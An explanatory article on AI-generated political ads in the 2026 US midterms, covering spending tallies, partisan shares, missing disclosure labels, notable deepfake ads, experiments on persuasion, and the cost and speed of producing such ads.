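# Why US campaigns keep using AI-generated ads after the 2026 midterms showed little persuasive effect

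## AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms: how many, who paid and what they showed

An AI-generated ad is a political ad whose images, video or voices were made wholly or partly with generative AI, software that produces such material from a written description. US campaigns and outside groups spent heavily on these ads in the 2026 midterms, the November 3 elections for Congress and many governorships, but research found little sign that the ads persuaded voters. NPR reported in November 2026 that campaigns are likely to keep using them anyway.

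What "spent heavily" means depends on how Americans buy political ads. Candidates buy them through their own campaigns, and parties buy them through bodies such as the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republican senators. Outside groups, which are organizations other than candidates' campaigns, buy much of the rest. The best known are super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate that spending with a candidate.

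Outside groups paid for most of the advertising in the most expensive Senate races. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group at Wesleyan University, tracks this spending. For September 28 to October 11, its *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) put ad spending in Ohio's Senate race at $100 million, 82 percent of it from outside groups. In Texas, where the Republican attorney general Ken Paxton faced the Democratic state representative James Talarico, outside groups spent $74 million, Talarico's campaign about $17 million and Paxton's campaign less than $700,000.

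The money pays for ads on broadcast and cable television, streaming services and social media. Researchers call streaming to a television set "connected TV" (CTV), which includes devices like Apple TV and apps like Hulu. The Wesleyan Media Project uses "digital" to mean ads on Meta, Google, Snapchat and X.

### The counts

The Wesleyan Media Project (2026) published its first tally of AI-generated ads on May 28. It had found 33 ads with at least $19.7 million in spending, and 20 of them had first run since the beginning of April. The project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), dated September 4, raised the count to 164 ads and just under $80 million. Six weeks later the count was 220 ads, which had run in 34 states with more than $137 million in spending, according to *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026), an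 article for the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections. The project had found less than $50,000 in spending on AI-generated ads for the whole 2024 cycle.

After the election, Deck (2026) gave another spending figure in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, a short item for the journalism site Nieman Lab. The total of $187 million was more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount. Deck credited Loreben Tuquero of Poynter, a journalism institute, but did not say who calculated the total.

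The $187 million figure appears to come from Wesleyan. If it is more than 3,000 times the 2024 total, that total was at most about $62,000, which is consistent with the project's "less than $50,000". The figure is also consistent with the pace of spending. Known spending grew by roughly $11 million a week between early September and October 11, and reaching $187 million by election day would take about $15 million a week, which is plausible for the end of a campaign. Still, this is an inference, and a different tracker with a similar figure for 2024 would fit equally well.

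| Count | Ads found | Placement spending | Republican share of ads | Republican share of spending | Ads without a disclosure label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | not given | 52% |
| September 4 | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 83% | 69% |
| Through October 11 | 220 | more than $137 million | 81% | 88% | 73% |
| After the election (Deck) | not given | $187 million | 90% | not given | not given |

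These sums are small compared with political advertising as a whole, though large for a technique that barely existed in the previous cycle. The Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026) reports just under $3 billion in ads for House, Senate and governor's races through August 9. The $80 million known in early September is less than 3 percent of that, compared with about 1 percent in May.

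### How researchers found the ads, and what the totals measure

No registry of AI-generated ads exists, and no federal rule requires sponsors to disclose their use of AI. The Wesleyan researchers therefore searched for ads that carried an AI disclaimer and followed news reports and notices from AdImpact, a company that tracks ad buys. Their coders, who watch political ads to classify them, also flagged any that looked synthetic, and the team then tried to confirm that those ads were AI-generated.

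These methods work best on ads that are labeled, notorious or strange. Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, said in May that the team could catch the obvious deepfakes (synthetic video or audio that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not) but would "miss less obvious uses of AI." A generated crowd or a cloned narrator's voice can easily pass for real. The team regards all its totals as undercounts, which is why the project's headlines include "at least."

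Some of the ads that raised the count from 33 to 164 may have been older ones found late, because the search improved during the year. In May the coders had only just started and had not caught up with the ads already on air. By September they were watching for AI visuals of all kinds. The comparison with 2024 has a similar weakness, since the project described its AI tracking as "a new line of analysis" in May 2026 and presumably did no such tracking two years earlier. Better searching could explain a doubling, perhaps more, but not plausibly a rise from under $50,000 to $137 million.

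The dollar totals include the cost of airing or promoting ads but not the cost of making them. AdImpact estimates what was spent to run each ad, and the Wesleyan team adds up the estimates. If a consultant makes a video in an afternoon with a cheap software subscription and a super PAC spends $2 million to air it on television, the ad adds $2 million to the total. If the campaign just posts the video on its own account and nobody pays to promote it, it adds nothing, however many people watch.

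The project lists any ad made even partly with AI. Rogelberg (2026) noted in a Fortune article, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, that AI can supply anything from a replacement for stock footage of a handshake to a candidate's likeness. One generated handshake in a thirty-second spot therefore brings the whole ad buy into the total. The figures err in both directions, because they leave out AI that nobody noticed and include a good deal of airtime in which AI played a minor part.

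Nearly all of the $187 million went to television stations, streaming services and online platforms for ad time, rather than to AI. Most sponsors would presumably have bought that time anyway and filled it with ads made some other way, such as by filming, so a campaign that gave up AI would not save its share of the money.

### Who paid

Republican candidates and allied groups sponsored 70 percent of the ads in the May count, 80 percent in September and 81 percent in October, when Greenwood put the Democratic share at 12 percent. The rest came from independent candidates and from groups advertising on nominally nonpartisan issues. Rogelberg reported that Republicans accounted for an even larger share of spending, 88 percent in October. Travis Ridout, another of the project's directors, attributes the gap to the party's friendlier view of the technology.

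The spending share may be higher than the ad share partly because of airtime rates, which have little to do with AI. In the weeks before an election, federal law entitles candidates, but not outside groups, to a station's lowest rate. Ridout said in October that Republicans relied more on outside groups for Senate advertising than Democrats did, and so paid more per ad. If the same was true of AI-generated ads, and nothing suggests otherwise, 88 percent of the dollars bought somewhat less than 88 percent of the airings.

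Deck reported that 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups, but if its count and the earlier one are part of the same series, the figure is more likely a share of spending. The earlier count of 220 ads was 81 percent Republican, which leaves about 42 ads from everyone else. For those 42 to make up a tenth of the total, the list would have to grow to about 420, with some 200 new ads in three weeks, all of them Republican. The Republican share of spending could reach 90 percent much more easily. It was already 88 percent in October, so only about 95 percent of the last $50 million would have to come from Republicans.

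Relying on news coverage could also skew the split between the parties. News outlets report deepfakes of opponents but not generated backgrounds, so a party that used AI only for things like backgrounds would appear to have hardly used it. It is unknown whether Democrats did this, but the list has almost seven Republican ads for each Democratic one, so they would have needed many unreported ads to close the gap.

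At least in the primaries, knowing the sponsor's party does little to predict the target's party. The deepfake that Franz highlighted in May, from the Maine governor's race, showed a Republican candidate holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back. In a Republican House primary in northern Kentucky, deepfake ads attacked both the incumbent, Thomas Massie, and the challenger, Ed Gallrein, according to a local report that the fact-checking organization PolitiFact (2026) listed among its sources on AI ads in Texas.

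### How many carried a label

The share of known AI-generated ads with a disclosure label, a notice in the ad that AI was used to make it, fell from 48 percent in May to 31 percent in September and 27 percent in October. *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) attributes the missing labels to a patchwork of state laws.

A better search would have lowered the share of labeled ads over the year even if no sponsor changed its habits, though sponsors may also have become less candid. The team found much of its May list by looking for ads with disclaimers, and the coders who could spot unlabeled ads had only just started. The true share of labeled ads is probably below 27 percent, because an unlabeled ad with nothing odd in it is the most likely to be missed.

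Sponsors also spent more per ad on unlabeled ads. In the September count, these made up 69 percent of the ads and 78 percent of the spending, which works out to an average of about $550,000 per unlabeled ad and $350,000 per labeled one.

### What the ads showed

In February, two weeks before the Texas primaries, the Texas Tribune (2026) described AI-generated ads ranging from animated satire to sophisticated deepfakes. It also noted that doctored and out-of-context pictures, or "cheapfakes", had been part of elections for years. The AI-generated ads about Talarico, who became the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas, covered most of the range.

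One AI-generated ad came from the National Republican Senatorial Committee. Reuters described it in March in a story that the Pakistani newspaper the Express Tribune also ran, *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026). In the ad, a smiling Talarico appears to stand in front of a Texas flag and recite social media posts to the camera, including one that calls radicalized white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat. At one point he appears to add, "So true. So true." Talarico wrote the posts years earlier but never filmed the video, which includes the words "AI-generated." Defenders of the ad can say that it quotes him accurately, while critics can say that it invents his performance, including the smile and tone of voice.

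Paxton's campaign made up the words too. Its ad, as Rogelberg described it, shows an AI-generated Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a monologue on God and gender. Talarico responded that he had tried to pass a law banning AI deepfakes "because they are misleading."

Citizens for Sanity, a conservative group, made little attempt at realism in its deepfake of Talarico, which showed him in a dress singing a 15-second parody of "Favorite Things". The ad was part of a campaign that cost six figures, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026). PolitiFact found that the group's AI ads had drawn roughly 1.4 million impressions on Facebook by June 22. Each appearance of an ad on a screen counts as an impression, so probably fewer people saw them.

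Other sponsors used AI to link their opponents to other politicians. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quoted the New York Times on Republican ads in which Democratic candidates appear next to Hillary Clinton or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, whom many Republican voters dislike. Ads used to do this by placing two photographs side by side, but generated video can show both people in the same room.

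The Washington Examiner wrote in June that campaigns used AI almost exclusively to attack opponents. That fairly describes the ads people noticed, though some sponsors also used AI to flatter their own candidate. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, did so in New Jersey's 2025 race for governor, early in the same two-year cycle. *Campaigns Make Use of AI in Attacks* (Caldwell, 2026) describes the largely AI-generated video, in which a narrator says that Gottheimer has been fighting for people all his life and his likeness climbs into a boxing ring with Donald Trump.

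## What the finding of little persuasive effect shows

The research that found AI-generated ads did little to sway voters in 2026 is available only in summaries. Its authors, design, sample and numbers remain unclear, as does the size of the effect it could have missed. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026), also published in November, similarly states that deepfakes are more likely to erode trust in elections and the media than to change how voters feel about any one candidate. But it bases this on earlier work by Jungherr and colleagues, not on tests of the 2026 ads.

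Political strategists and experts had said in March that the ads appeared to be effective, according to the Reuters story in the Express Tribune.

Other experiments can still show what a finding of little effect would mean and how surprising it would be. The most useful are randomized ad tests, in which researchers assign people by chance to see one ad, a different ad or no ad, then compare their answers.

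### What "no effect" can mean

Suppose researchers show one group of voters an AI-generated ad and another group an unrelated video, and the two groups then support the candidate equally. The ad did no better than no ad, which undermines the case for buying it, since the sponsor is paying for airtime that wins no votes. Low production costs do not make the ad worth buying, because nearly all of the $187 million that Deck reported went to airtime.

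If the second group instead sees a conventional ad that makes the same argument, and the groups again answer alike, the AI-generated ad did no better or worse than the conventional one. The sponsor should then choose whichever costs less to make, so this finding of "no effect" supports using AI if the AI-generated ad is cheaper.

A finding that AI-generated and conventional ads persuade equally well supports using AI to save money only if the conventional ad works. If neither ad wins votes, the campaign spends less on production but still wastes what it spends on airtime. A good test therefore needs at least three groups, with one shown the AI-generated ad, one shown the conventional ad and one shown neither.

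It can be hard to choose a conventional ad to compare with an AI-generated one. If AI supplied a handshake in the background, the obvious alternative is stock footage of a handshake. An AI-generated ad showing James Talarico singing in a dress has no obvious alternative. The conventional version could use an actor, a cartoon or a narrator reading Talarico's old posts, and the AI-generated ad might be more persuasive than one of these and less persuasive than another.

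"No effect" can also mean that candidates who used AI-generated ads did no better at the polls than those who did not. This can be true even if the ads worked, because an ad might gain a candidate one point in a race the candidate still loses by ten.

In each case, researchers found a null effect, a measured difference too small to tell apart from zero. The true effect may still differ from zero, and an average near zero can hide gains among some viewers and losses among others. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) argued, partly from experiments with disclosure labels, that AI-generated ads might backfire. How much a null effect should worry a campaign depends on how large an effect the campaign had reason to expect and whether the study was big enough to find it.

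### What ordinary political ads achieve

Ordinary political ads do not persuade many people either. In *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran the same experiment 59 times over successive weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign, testing 49 of the campaign's real ads with 34,000 participants.

Coppock and his co-authors repeated the experiment to test a common excuse for small average effects, that ads work well in the right circumstances but the average hides it. They compared ads from candidates with ads from outside groups, Democratic viewers with Republican ones, and different messages and moments in the campaign. The effects were small in every comparison.

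Coppock said in a Yale release, *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), that the effects of political ads were "small but detectable" and could decide a close election. In a House race with 350,000 votes, an ad campaign that moves 0.2 percent of voters, or 700 people, from one candidate to the other changes the margin by 1,400 votes.

In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) estimated the average ad's effect from a larger collection of experiments. They analyzed every test that 51 campaign organizations had run in 2018 and 2020 through Swayable, a company that tests ads on survey respondents. The tests covered 617 ads and more than 500,000 people. Because the researchers had all the tests, campaigns could not share only the successful ones.

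The average ad moved vote choice by 2.3 percentage points in 2018. In 2020, the average was 1.2 points in races below the presidency and 0.8 points in the presidential race. Some ads did better than others, but not by much. The standard deviation of the true effects, which measures how far a typical ad is from the average, was 1.4 points in 2018, as corrected in *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*. In 2020, it was 0.5 points in races below the presidency and 0.3 points in the presidential race.

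Hewitt and colleagues also examined theories from scholars and campaign professionals about which ads do well, including theories about tone, emotion, the choice of speaker and whether low production quality loses votes. They found at best limited evidence for any of them, and what seemed to work in 2018 often failed in 2020. If features like these make so little consistent difference, there is little reason to expect the software that made the pictures to make a large one. However, the ads they studied came from Democratic and other left-leaning organizations, while Republicans sponsored most of the AI-generated ads of 2026.

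These are also effects on people who have just watched an ad in a survey. A voter at home may be looking at a phone, will see the other side's ads too, and may not vote for another month. Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller effects in the field. The errata to their paper give a conversion factor of about 100, so a survey effect of 1.51 points becomes 0.015 points. Campaigns make up some of the difference by showing ads many times to many people.

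Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) measured votes directly. In a randomized field experiment, they ran digital ads that collected more than 1.1 million impressions and compared the Democratic vote share across precincts. The effect was small, and they estimated it fairly precisely, so they are unlikely to have missed a large effect. They also cite earlier evidence that any persuasion fades quickly.

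A finding that AI-generated ads had little persuasive effect in a general election would roughly match what researchers find for political ads of any kind. It would show that AI-generated ads are less persuasive than conventional ones only if conventional ads in the same study had a larger effect.

### How many people a test needs

Studies can easily miss effects this small. A study's statistical power is the probability that it will detect a real effect, and researchers commonly aim for 80 percent. They also commonly test at the 5 percent level, so if an ad did nothing, chance would produce a "significant" result one time in twenty.

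An ad might raise a candidate's support from 50 to 51 percent. Each person either supports the candidate or does not, so individual answers have a standard deviation of 50 points. If *n* people see the ad and another *n* do not, the difference in support between the groups has a standard error of 50 × √(2/*n*) points. This is the typical size of the error caused by chance in who ends up in each group.

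A measured difference is significant at the 5 percent level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen 80 percent of the time, the true difference has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero, which is 1.96 plus 0.84. Setting 2.8 × 50 × √(2/*n*) equal to 1 gives an *n* of about 39,000 people per group, so the study needs about 78,000 people to find a one-point effect.

Even with 1,000 people per group, the standard error is 2.2 points, so a study would detect the one-point effect only about 7 percent of the time. The other 93 percent of the time, it would report a null effect for an ad that works about as well as political ads usually do. The occasional significant result would overstate the effect, because the measured difference would have to be at least 4.4 points, more than four times the true effect.

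Halving the difference quadruples the number of people, as the table shows for the averages that Hewitt and colleagues found.

| True difference in vote choice | An example of a difference this size | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 points | Average ad against no ad, 2018 | 7,400 |
| 1.2 points | Average ad against no ad, 2020 races below the presidency | 27,000 |
| 1 point | The worked example | 39,000 |
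| 0.8 points | Average ad against no ad, 2020 presidential race | 61,000 |
| 0.5 points | An average ad against one that is a standard deviation better, 2020 races below the presidency | 157,000 |

The last row matters most for choosing between AI-generated and conventionally filmed ads. The difference in effect between two ads for the same candidate is usually smaller than the effect of either ad compared with no ad, so a study needs far more participants to detect it. Most studies that compare an AI-generated ad with a conventional one will therefore find no statistically significant difference, even if one exists.

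Researchers can survey fewer people if they ask about vote choice both before and after showing the ad. Most people give the same answer both times, so subtracting the first answer from the second removes much of the noise. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.9, the worked example needs about 7,500 people per group instead of 39,000, which is still a large survey for one ad.

In a presentation on its archive, which includes a few videos that are not ads, Swayable reported that 60 percent of the results were positive, but only 13 percent were both positive and significant at the 95 percent confidence level. If no ad had worked, about half the results would have been positive and 2.5 percent would have been positive and significant by chance. So some of the ads clearly persuaded people, but most of the campaigns that paid for a test could not have shown that their ad did.

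Before switching to AI, a campaign would want evidence that any loss of persuasion is small. A study that finds no difference provides this only if its margin of error is small. If the margin is one percentage point either way, the AI-generated ad is at worst about a point less persuasive. A simple comparison needs about 19,000 people per group to reach that precision, and a loss of one point would still equal the average ad's whole effect.

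### Tests of AI-generated ads

At least one group, Higher Ground Labs, has tested political ads made with AI against both human-made ads and no ad. For the August 2024 test, reported in *AI and Political Ad Content* (2024), this funder of Democratic campaign technology hired agencies that already worked in politics to make short video and image ads about abortion, aimed at changing people's vote for president. The agencies worked under four sets of instructions, each calling for more AI than the last. Higher Ground Labs tested the 15 resulting ads and a placebo on 37,867 adults in 11 battleground states.

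AI-assisted ads could match the human-made ones, but not consistently, and the savings in time and money were also inconsistent. Greater use of AI was associated with better results. Higher Ground Labs found no sign of backlash and concluded that campaigns could safely experiment.

This is the most relevant evidence for the claim that AI-generated ads do as well as conventional ones, but it is weaker than the sample size suggests. If the respondents were divided evenly among the 15 ads and the placebo, about 2,400 people saw each. Without further adjustment, a comparison of two groups that size has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about four points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The study would therefore usually have found an AI-generated ad that persuaded nobody "on par" with a human-made ad of average quality. Pooling several ads and adjusting for respondents'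 earlier opinions both help, but neither would make a half-point difference easy to detect.

The pattern of better results with more AI is also hard to interpret, because different agencies made the ads. Higher Ground Labs says teams with more AI expertise had an advantage. With only a few ads at each level of AI use, one talented team could account for the whole pattern.

*A deepfake against the real speaker*

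A more recent experiment is often cited as evidence that deepfakes are persuasive. In *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, a Utah Valley University study from June, Amacher, Banner and colleagues (2026) reported that deepfakes influenced potential voters as effectively as real videos. They asked 632 people how they would vote on a fictional ballot initiative about federal housing assistance, showed each person one of four videos, and then asked again. One real and one AI-generated video supported the initiative, and one of each opposed it.

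To make the deepfakes, the team filmed two researchers reading the same script and used AI to replace one's face and voice with the other's. TechBuzz News (2026) reported that the team did this in a weekend with a student's old laptop and open-source or low-cost software.

The change in opinion did not differ significantly between people who saw real videos and people who saw synthetic ones. That could also happen if neither kind of video changed anyone's mind. Every participant saw a video, so the study could not measure how much people's answers would have shifted without one. The result therefore does not establish what Banner told reporters, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* (2026), that it "shows just how successful deepfake disinformation operations could be".

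The team's measure of opinion change makes this worse. They took the absolute difference between each person's first and second answers, so someone won over by a video in favor of the initiative counts the same as someone put off by it. The measure adds together shifts that would cancel out in an election. People also tend to answer slightly differently when asked the same question twice, and the measure counts all of that variation as influence.

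The sample was also small. If half the participants saw a deepfake, each group had 316 people. With groups that size, a simple test of vote choice has an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap only if it is at least about 11 points, several times the effect of an average ad. The differences in credibility ratings were not significant either, so the summary's claim that synthetic speakers earned "equal or higher" ratings is similarly weak.

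The experiment did show convincingly that people could not spot the deepfakes. Only 16.4 percent of those who saw one identified it, and 58.7 percent thought it was real. Again assuming equal groups, the overall figures imply that about 22 percent of those who watched a real video called it a deepfake, so participants were somewhat more suspicious of the real videos than of the fakes.

This lends some support to the view that AI can replace a filmed speaker without weakening the message. A campaign that wants a pleasant stranger to read a script about housing could probably use an AI-generated one. But the study leaves open whether it helps a campaign to fabricate a performance by an opponent voters already know, as the notorious ads of 2026 did. The researchers also chose a topic unlikely to stir strong feelings, and the initiative was not tied to a party. Persuasion is generally easier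 in those conditions than in a Senate race.

An older experiment did use a well-known politician. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes two survey experiments from fall 2020 with 5,724 respondents. In one, people scrolled through a Facebook-style feed of real news stories. Some feeds also contained an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, who had recently run for the Democratic presidential nomination. The scandal appeared as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a text or a skit by an impersonator. Other feeds had an ordinary attack ad or no fake news.

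The video deceived about 42 percent of the people who saw it, no more than the other formats did. Christopher Lucas, one of the researchers, said the results fit a familiar pattern in which people doubt a scandal more readily if it hurts their own party. People can be deceived without changing their vote, and video generators have improved greatly since 2020. Still, the experiment suggests that the accusation accounted for most of the deception and the synthetic footage added little, which would favor the cheapest format.

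*Human-made ads against AI-made ads*

The evidence that human-made ads work better comes from a study of 20 consumer ads, none of them political, for products and companies such as Cheerios, Febreze, Fiat and the pet retailer Chewy. Syracuse University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026) announced the results in May. Greenwood (2026) reported them to campaign professionals in September in *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds*, and noted that the study was about brands rather than politics.

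For Ipsos' *AI Ads Are Good Enough* (2026), the research firm and two Syracuse professors began the comparison with ten real ads from major brands. Google's Gemini inferred instructions that might have produced each ad, then turned them into a list of shots for a new one. OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 made the new ad from that list. The researchers discarded attempts with visible errors but did no editing. They then showed the ads to 3,000 US consumers.

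The human-made ads scored 14 percent higher on an index of short-term sales impact and 17 percent higher on an index of long-term effects on the brand. Greenwood described the AI ads as 14 and 17 percent weaker, which slightly overstates the gap. Measured against the human-made ads' scores, the AI ads were about 12 and 15 percent weaker.

Viewers also found the human-made ads more entertaining, by 55 percent to 48 percent. Only a quarter of those who saw an AI ad were even somewhat confident that AI had made it, so the weakness probably lay more in the ads themselves than in prejudice against AI.

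These results may not fully carry over to politics. The test put AI at a disadvantage because nobody edited the output or wrote the script, whereas a political consultant might generate the pictures with AI but write the words and cut the ad by hand. The human-made ads were also professional work for large companies, while a candidate for a state legislature is more likely to be choosing between AI and a cheap video, or no video.

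Campaigns may learn more from how the results varied by type of ad than from the average. AI did best with direct ads that presented a problem and a solution, and worst with ads that needed a story or an emotional idea. For Chewy, the human-made holiday ad was the most effective of all 20, while its AI counterpart was average. For Cheerios, both versions scored near the top of Ipsos' database. Many attack ads are similarly direct, naming something the opponent did and telling viewers to vote the other way. An ad about a candidate's childhood is closer to the Chewy ad. AI would therefore be a better substitute in attack ads than in biographical ones, but this is a guess until someone tests it with political ads.

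### Why election results cannot settle it

Commentators usually judge campaign ads by who won. In June, the Republican television personality Spencer Pratt seemed to be advancing to the general election for mayor of Los Angeles, helped by AI-generated videos that mocked the incumbent, Karen Bass. Time magazine called the ads "often effective". The videos hadn't changed, but within about a week further vote counts had put Pratt out of the race, and Washington Monthly (2026) suggested that human intelligence might still have the advantage over AI.

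Pratt was a Republican in a heavily Democratic city, and most of the videos came from people outside the campaign. The result does not show whether Pratt would have received fewer votes without them. Similarly, Steve Hilton's loss in the race for governor of California does not show whether he would have done worse without the ad in which he appeared as an AI-generated gladiator (Amos, 2026, *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising*).

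Thomas Massie's loss in the Republican primary in northern Kentucky is weak evidence that AI-generated ads persuade voters. The Washington Times (2026) described an AI-generated attack ad that showed Massie, the incumbent, holding hands with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ilhan Omar and checking into a hotel. But Donald Trump had backed the challenger, Ed Gallrein, and other deepfake ads had attacked Gallrein. One side's AI-generated ads would therefore have appeared to work whichever candidate lost.

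Candidates' claims are weak evidence of whether deepfakes affect elections. Amacher and colleagues observe that the targets of deepfakes often say the videos swung the election, while those who benefit play them down. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* reports that one candidate for mayor in Louisiana partly blamed a deepfake for losing.

Averaging over many races would not solve the problem, mainly because most of the sponsors in 2026 were Republicans. Their party held the White House, and a president's party usually loses ground in midterms. Suppose that AI-generated ads support 85 Republicans and 15 Democrats, which is roughly the split in the October count. Suppose also that the national mood costs each Republican three points compared with the previous election and gives each Democrat three, while the ads gain every candidate half a point. On average, these candidates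 would do 1.6 points worse than last time, even though the ads had helped all of them.

Comparing Republicans only with other Republicans removes most of the national swing but doesn't account for which races had AI ads. Outside groups put their money into close contests, where a strong opponent is also spending heavily. A campaign that is falling behind may be more willing to try a stunt. In both cases, the ads would appear alongside poor results that they did not cause. The bias could also run in the opposite direction if the campaigns that adopted AI early were better run.

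Other spending also makes the effect of AI-generated ads hard to measure. In the Texas Senate race, outside groups paid for both AI-generated and conventional ads. No statistical adjustment can reliably isolate how much the ads showing an AI-generated Talarico changed the result, especially if the true effect is a fraction of a point.

As The New Republic pointed out, a candidate cannot run two campaigns and use one as the control group, and no candidate will stop advertising just to find out whether it works. But sponsors could test AI-generated ads without withholding advertising from any precinct. They could randomly assign precincts to get either the AI-generated or the conventional version of a digital ad, then compare the votes, much as Coppock, Green and Porter compared precincts with and without ads. A single campaign would probably have too few precincts to detect the difference,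 so several would have to run the same experiment and combine their results.

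## The case from cost and speed

An AI-generated ad that persuades no better than a conventional one is still worth making if it costs less and is ready sooner. The campaign can spend the savings on airtime and answer an attack while voters are still hearing about it. The ad can be worth making even if it wins slightly fewer votes per showing, because the extra showings may make up the difference.

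Republican operatives made this case well before the midterms. In 2025 the National Republican Senatorial Committee told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that AI "can save thousands of dollars and hours, if not days, of work." In April 2026 the Axios article *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* reported that Republicans found AI-generated ads cheaper and easier to make than traditional commercials.

How much cheaper is hard to pin down. Most published prices come from companies that sell one kind of ad or the other.

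### Making a conventional ad

*How a Campaign Ad Gets Made* (Blake, 2016), an ABC News article, describes how strategists first use polls and focus groups to decide what to say about the candidate and the opponent. Media firms propose scripts, and the campaign picks one. The firm then films the candidate or supporters or, much more quickly, assembles the ad from existing footage. After a few rounds of edits and final approval, the ad goes to the stations.

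*Political TV Spot Production Cost in 2026*, from Beverly Boy Productions, a video company that works for campaigns, lists prices for a 30-second ad. An ad in which the candidate just talks to the camera costs $5,000 to $15,000. Filming on location and licensing music raise the price to between $15,000 and $35,000, and actors, drones or several days of shooting can raise it to $75,000 or more. The company tells state legislative and local candidates to budget $3,000 to $10,000 per ad, while campaigns for Senate or governor routinely spend $25,000 to $100,000 or more on a major one. These figures are more like a price list than a survey of what campaigns paid.

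Planning often takes weeks, but a firm in a hurry can do the rest in two days. The table follows the schedule in Beverly Boy Productions' *The Political Video Production Timeline*, which starts when the campaign approves the script. The last column is an assessment of what would change if AI generated all the pictures and sound.

| Step | Hours after script approval | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
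| Booking the crew, location and speakers | 0–4 | Removes nearly all of it |
| Filming | 4–12 | Removes it |
| Editing, music, graphics and revisions | 12–30 | Shortens some of it, but adds generating and sorting material |
| Legal review and required notices | 30–40 | Saves nothing, and may add a disclosure label |
| Making the file formats and delivering them | 40–48 | Saves little |

Rushing adds 25 to 50 percent to the price of editing. The company also says that a 48-hour turnaround is possible only if crews, editors and a system for legal review are already in place. A Senate campaign probably has all that on call, while a county party committee probably doesn't.

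### Making an AI-generated ad

A good example of a fast, cheap AI-generated ad is "Name That Nancy", a 30-second online ad from the 2026 Republican primary for governor of South Carolina. In the ad, game show contestants hear a quotation and guess whether it came from Nancy Mace, a Republican congresswoman, or Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic House speaker. FP1 Strategies, a Republican ad firm, made the ad for a super PAC supporting one of Mace's opponents and used AI to generate the studio, audience and contestants.

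Trent Wisecup, a partner at FP1, said in *'A Parody Tool'* (Campaigns & Elections) that the firm made the ad "in a day" and that the client paid only the production fee. FP1 hired no actors, built no set and avoided a weeklong shoot. Wisecup didn't say how much the fee was, but the article says the ad cost a small fraction of what filming it would have.

Someone still has to write a script and turn it into descriptions of shots. The software produces images or clips from these descriptions, and the ad maker throws out the bad ones, animates the rest if necessary, adds voices and music, and edits the ad. Much of the work is sorting the output. MediaPost, a trade publication, describes a commercial whose maker generated roughly 300 images and then chose the ones that fit the story.

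An elaborate AI-generated ad can take longer to make than a rushed conventional one. In Louisiana's 5th Congressional District, the consultant Lionel Rainey made an ad with AI-generated visuals, voices and music. Its only real image was of the candidate and his family. Talk 107.3's *AI Political Ads Hit Louisiana Campaign Trail as 2026 Races Heat Up* (2026) reported that a small team spent several days refining it. The ad cost far less than the hundreds of thousands of dollars the station said a traditional one could cost, but that price would be very high for a House race. Beverly Boy gives a range of $10,000 to $40,000 for congressional campaigns.

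In one of the simplest cases, the Republican committee of Loudoun County, Virginia, posted a fake video on X in which Abigail Spanberger, the state's Democratic governor, promises with a sinister smile never to take people's guns. Thompson (2026), in *Republican Committee Published Fake AI Campaign Video*, found that an AI tool had animated two still portraits from 2023. The committee therefore needed no crew or new footage.

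Few actual prices for AI-generated ads are available. DesignRush's *Kalshi’s $2K NBA Finals AI Ad Shows Why Big-Budget Commercials Are Dying* says that Kalshi, which runs betting markets on real-world events, spent $2,000 on a commercial that aired nationally during the NBA Finals. It puts subscriptions to AI video services at $30 to $500 a month. David Naffis, who heads the TV advertising platform Adwave, wrote in Campaigns & Elections' *The 2026 Midterms Are Where AI Meets the TV Ad* (2026) that entry-level production now costs "in the hundreds of dollars."

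The percentage saved at these prices depends heavily on what the AI ad is compared with. DesignRush, a directory of marketing agencies, says that AI cut Kalshi's costs by about 99.2 percent, which implies that a conventional ad would have cost $250,000. A local candidate who made a $2,000 AI ad instead of a $5,000 ad of themselves talking to a camera would save 60 percent.

### The work that remains

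AI can draft a script, but experienced writers could already do that quickly. Wisecup used to take about five minutes to write one that a client would approve. In *AI Didn’t Make Me Faster. It Made Me Better* (2026), an essay published a week after the election, he writes that AI has "added significant hours to my work week." He has Google's Gemini grade each big script, revises until it gets an A, and then submits it to Anthropic's Claude. For the most important projects, he also tests the ad on simulated voters.

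Wisecup chose to spend those hours on better scripts, so FP1 still avoided a week of filming. But the extra work makes it less clear that AI saves time overall. If rival firms also spend their spare hours polishing ads, AI may give campaigns better ads rather than faster ones.

When a campaign uses AI to make the pictures for an attack ad, someone on the campaign still has to find evidence for the accusation and check that it supports the ad. Kat Wall, a Republican candidate for the Texas House, posted a parody that used deepfakes of Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping to attack the incumbent, Angelia Orr. Wall's spokesperson told The Texas Tribune that the campaign used AI only for points it could document, and that it cited its sources so viewers could find the proof.

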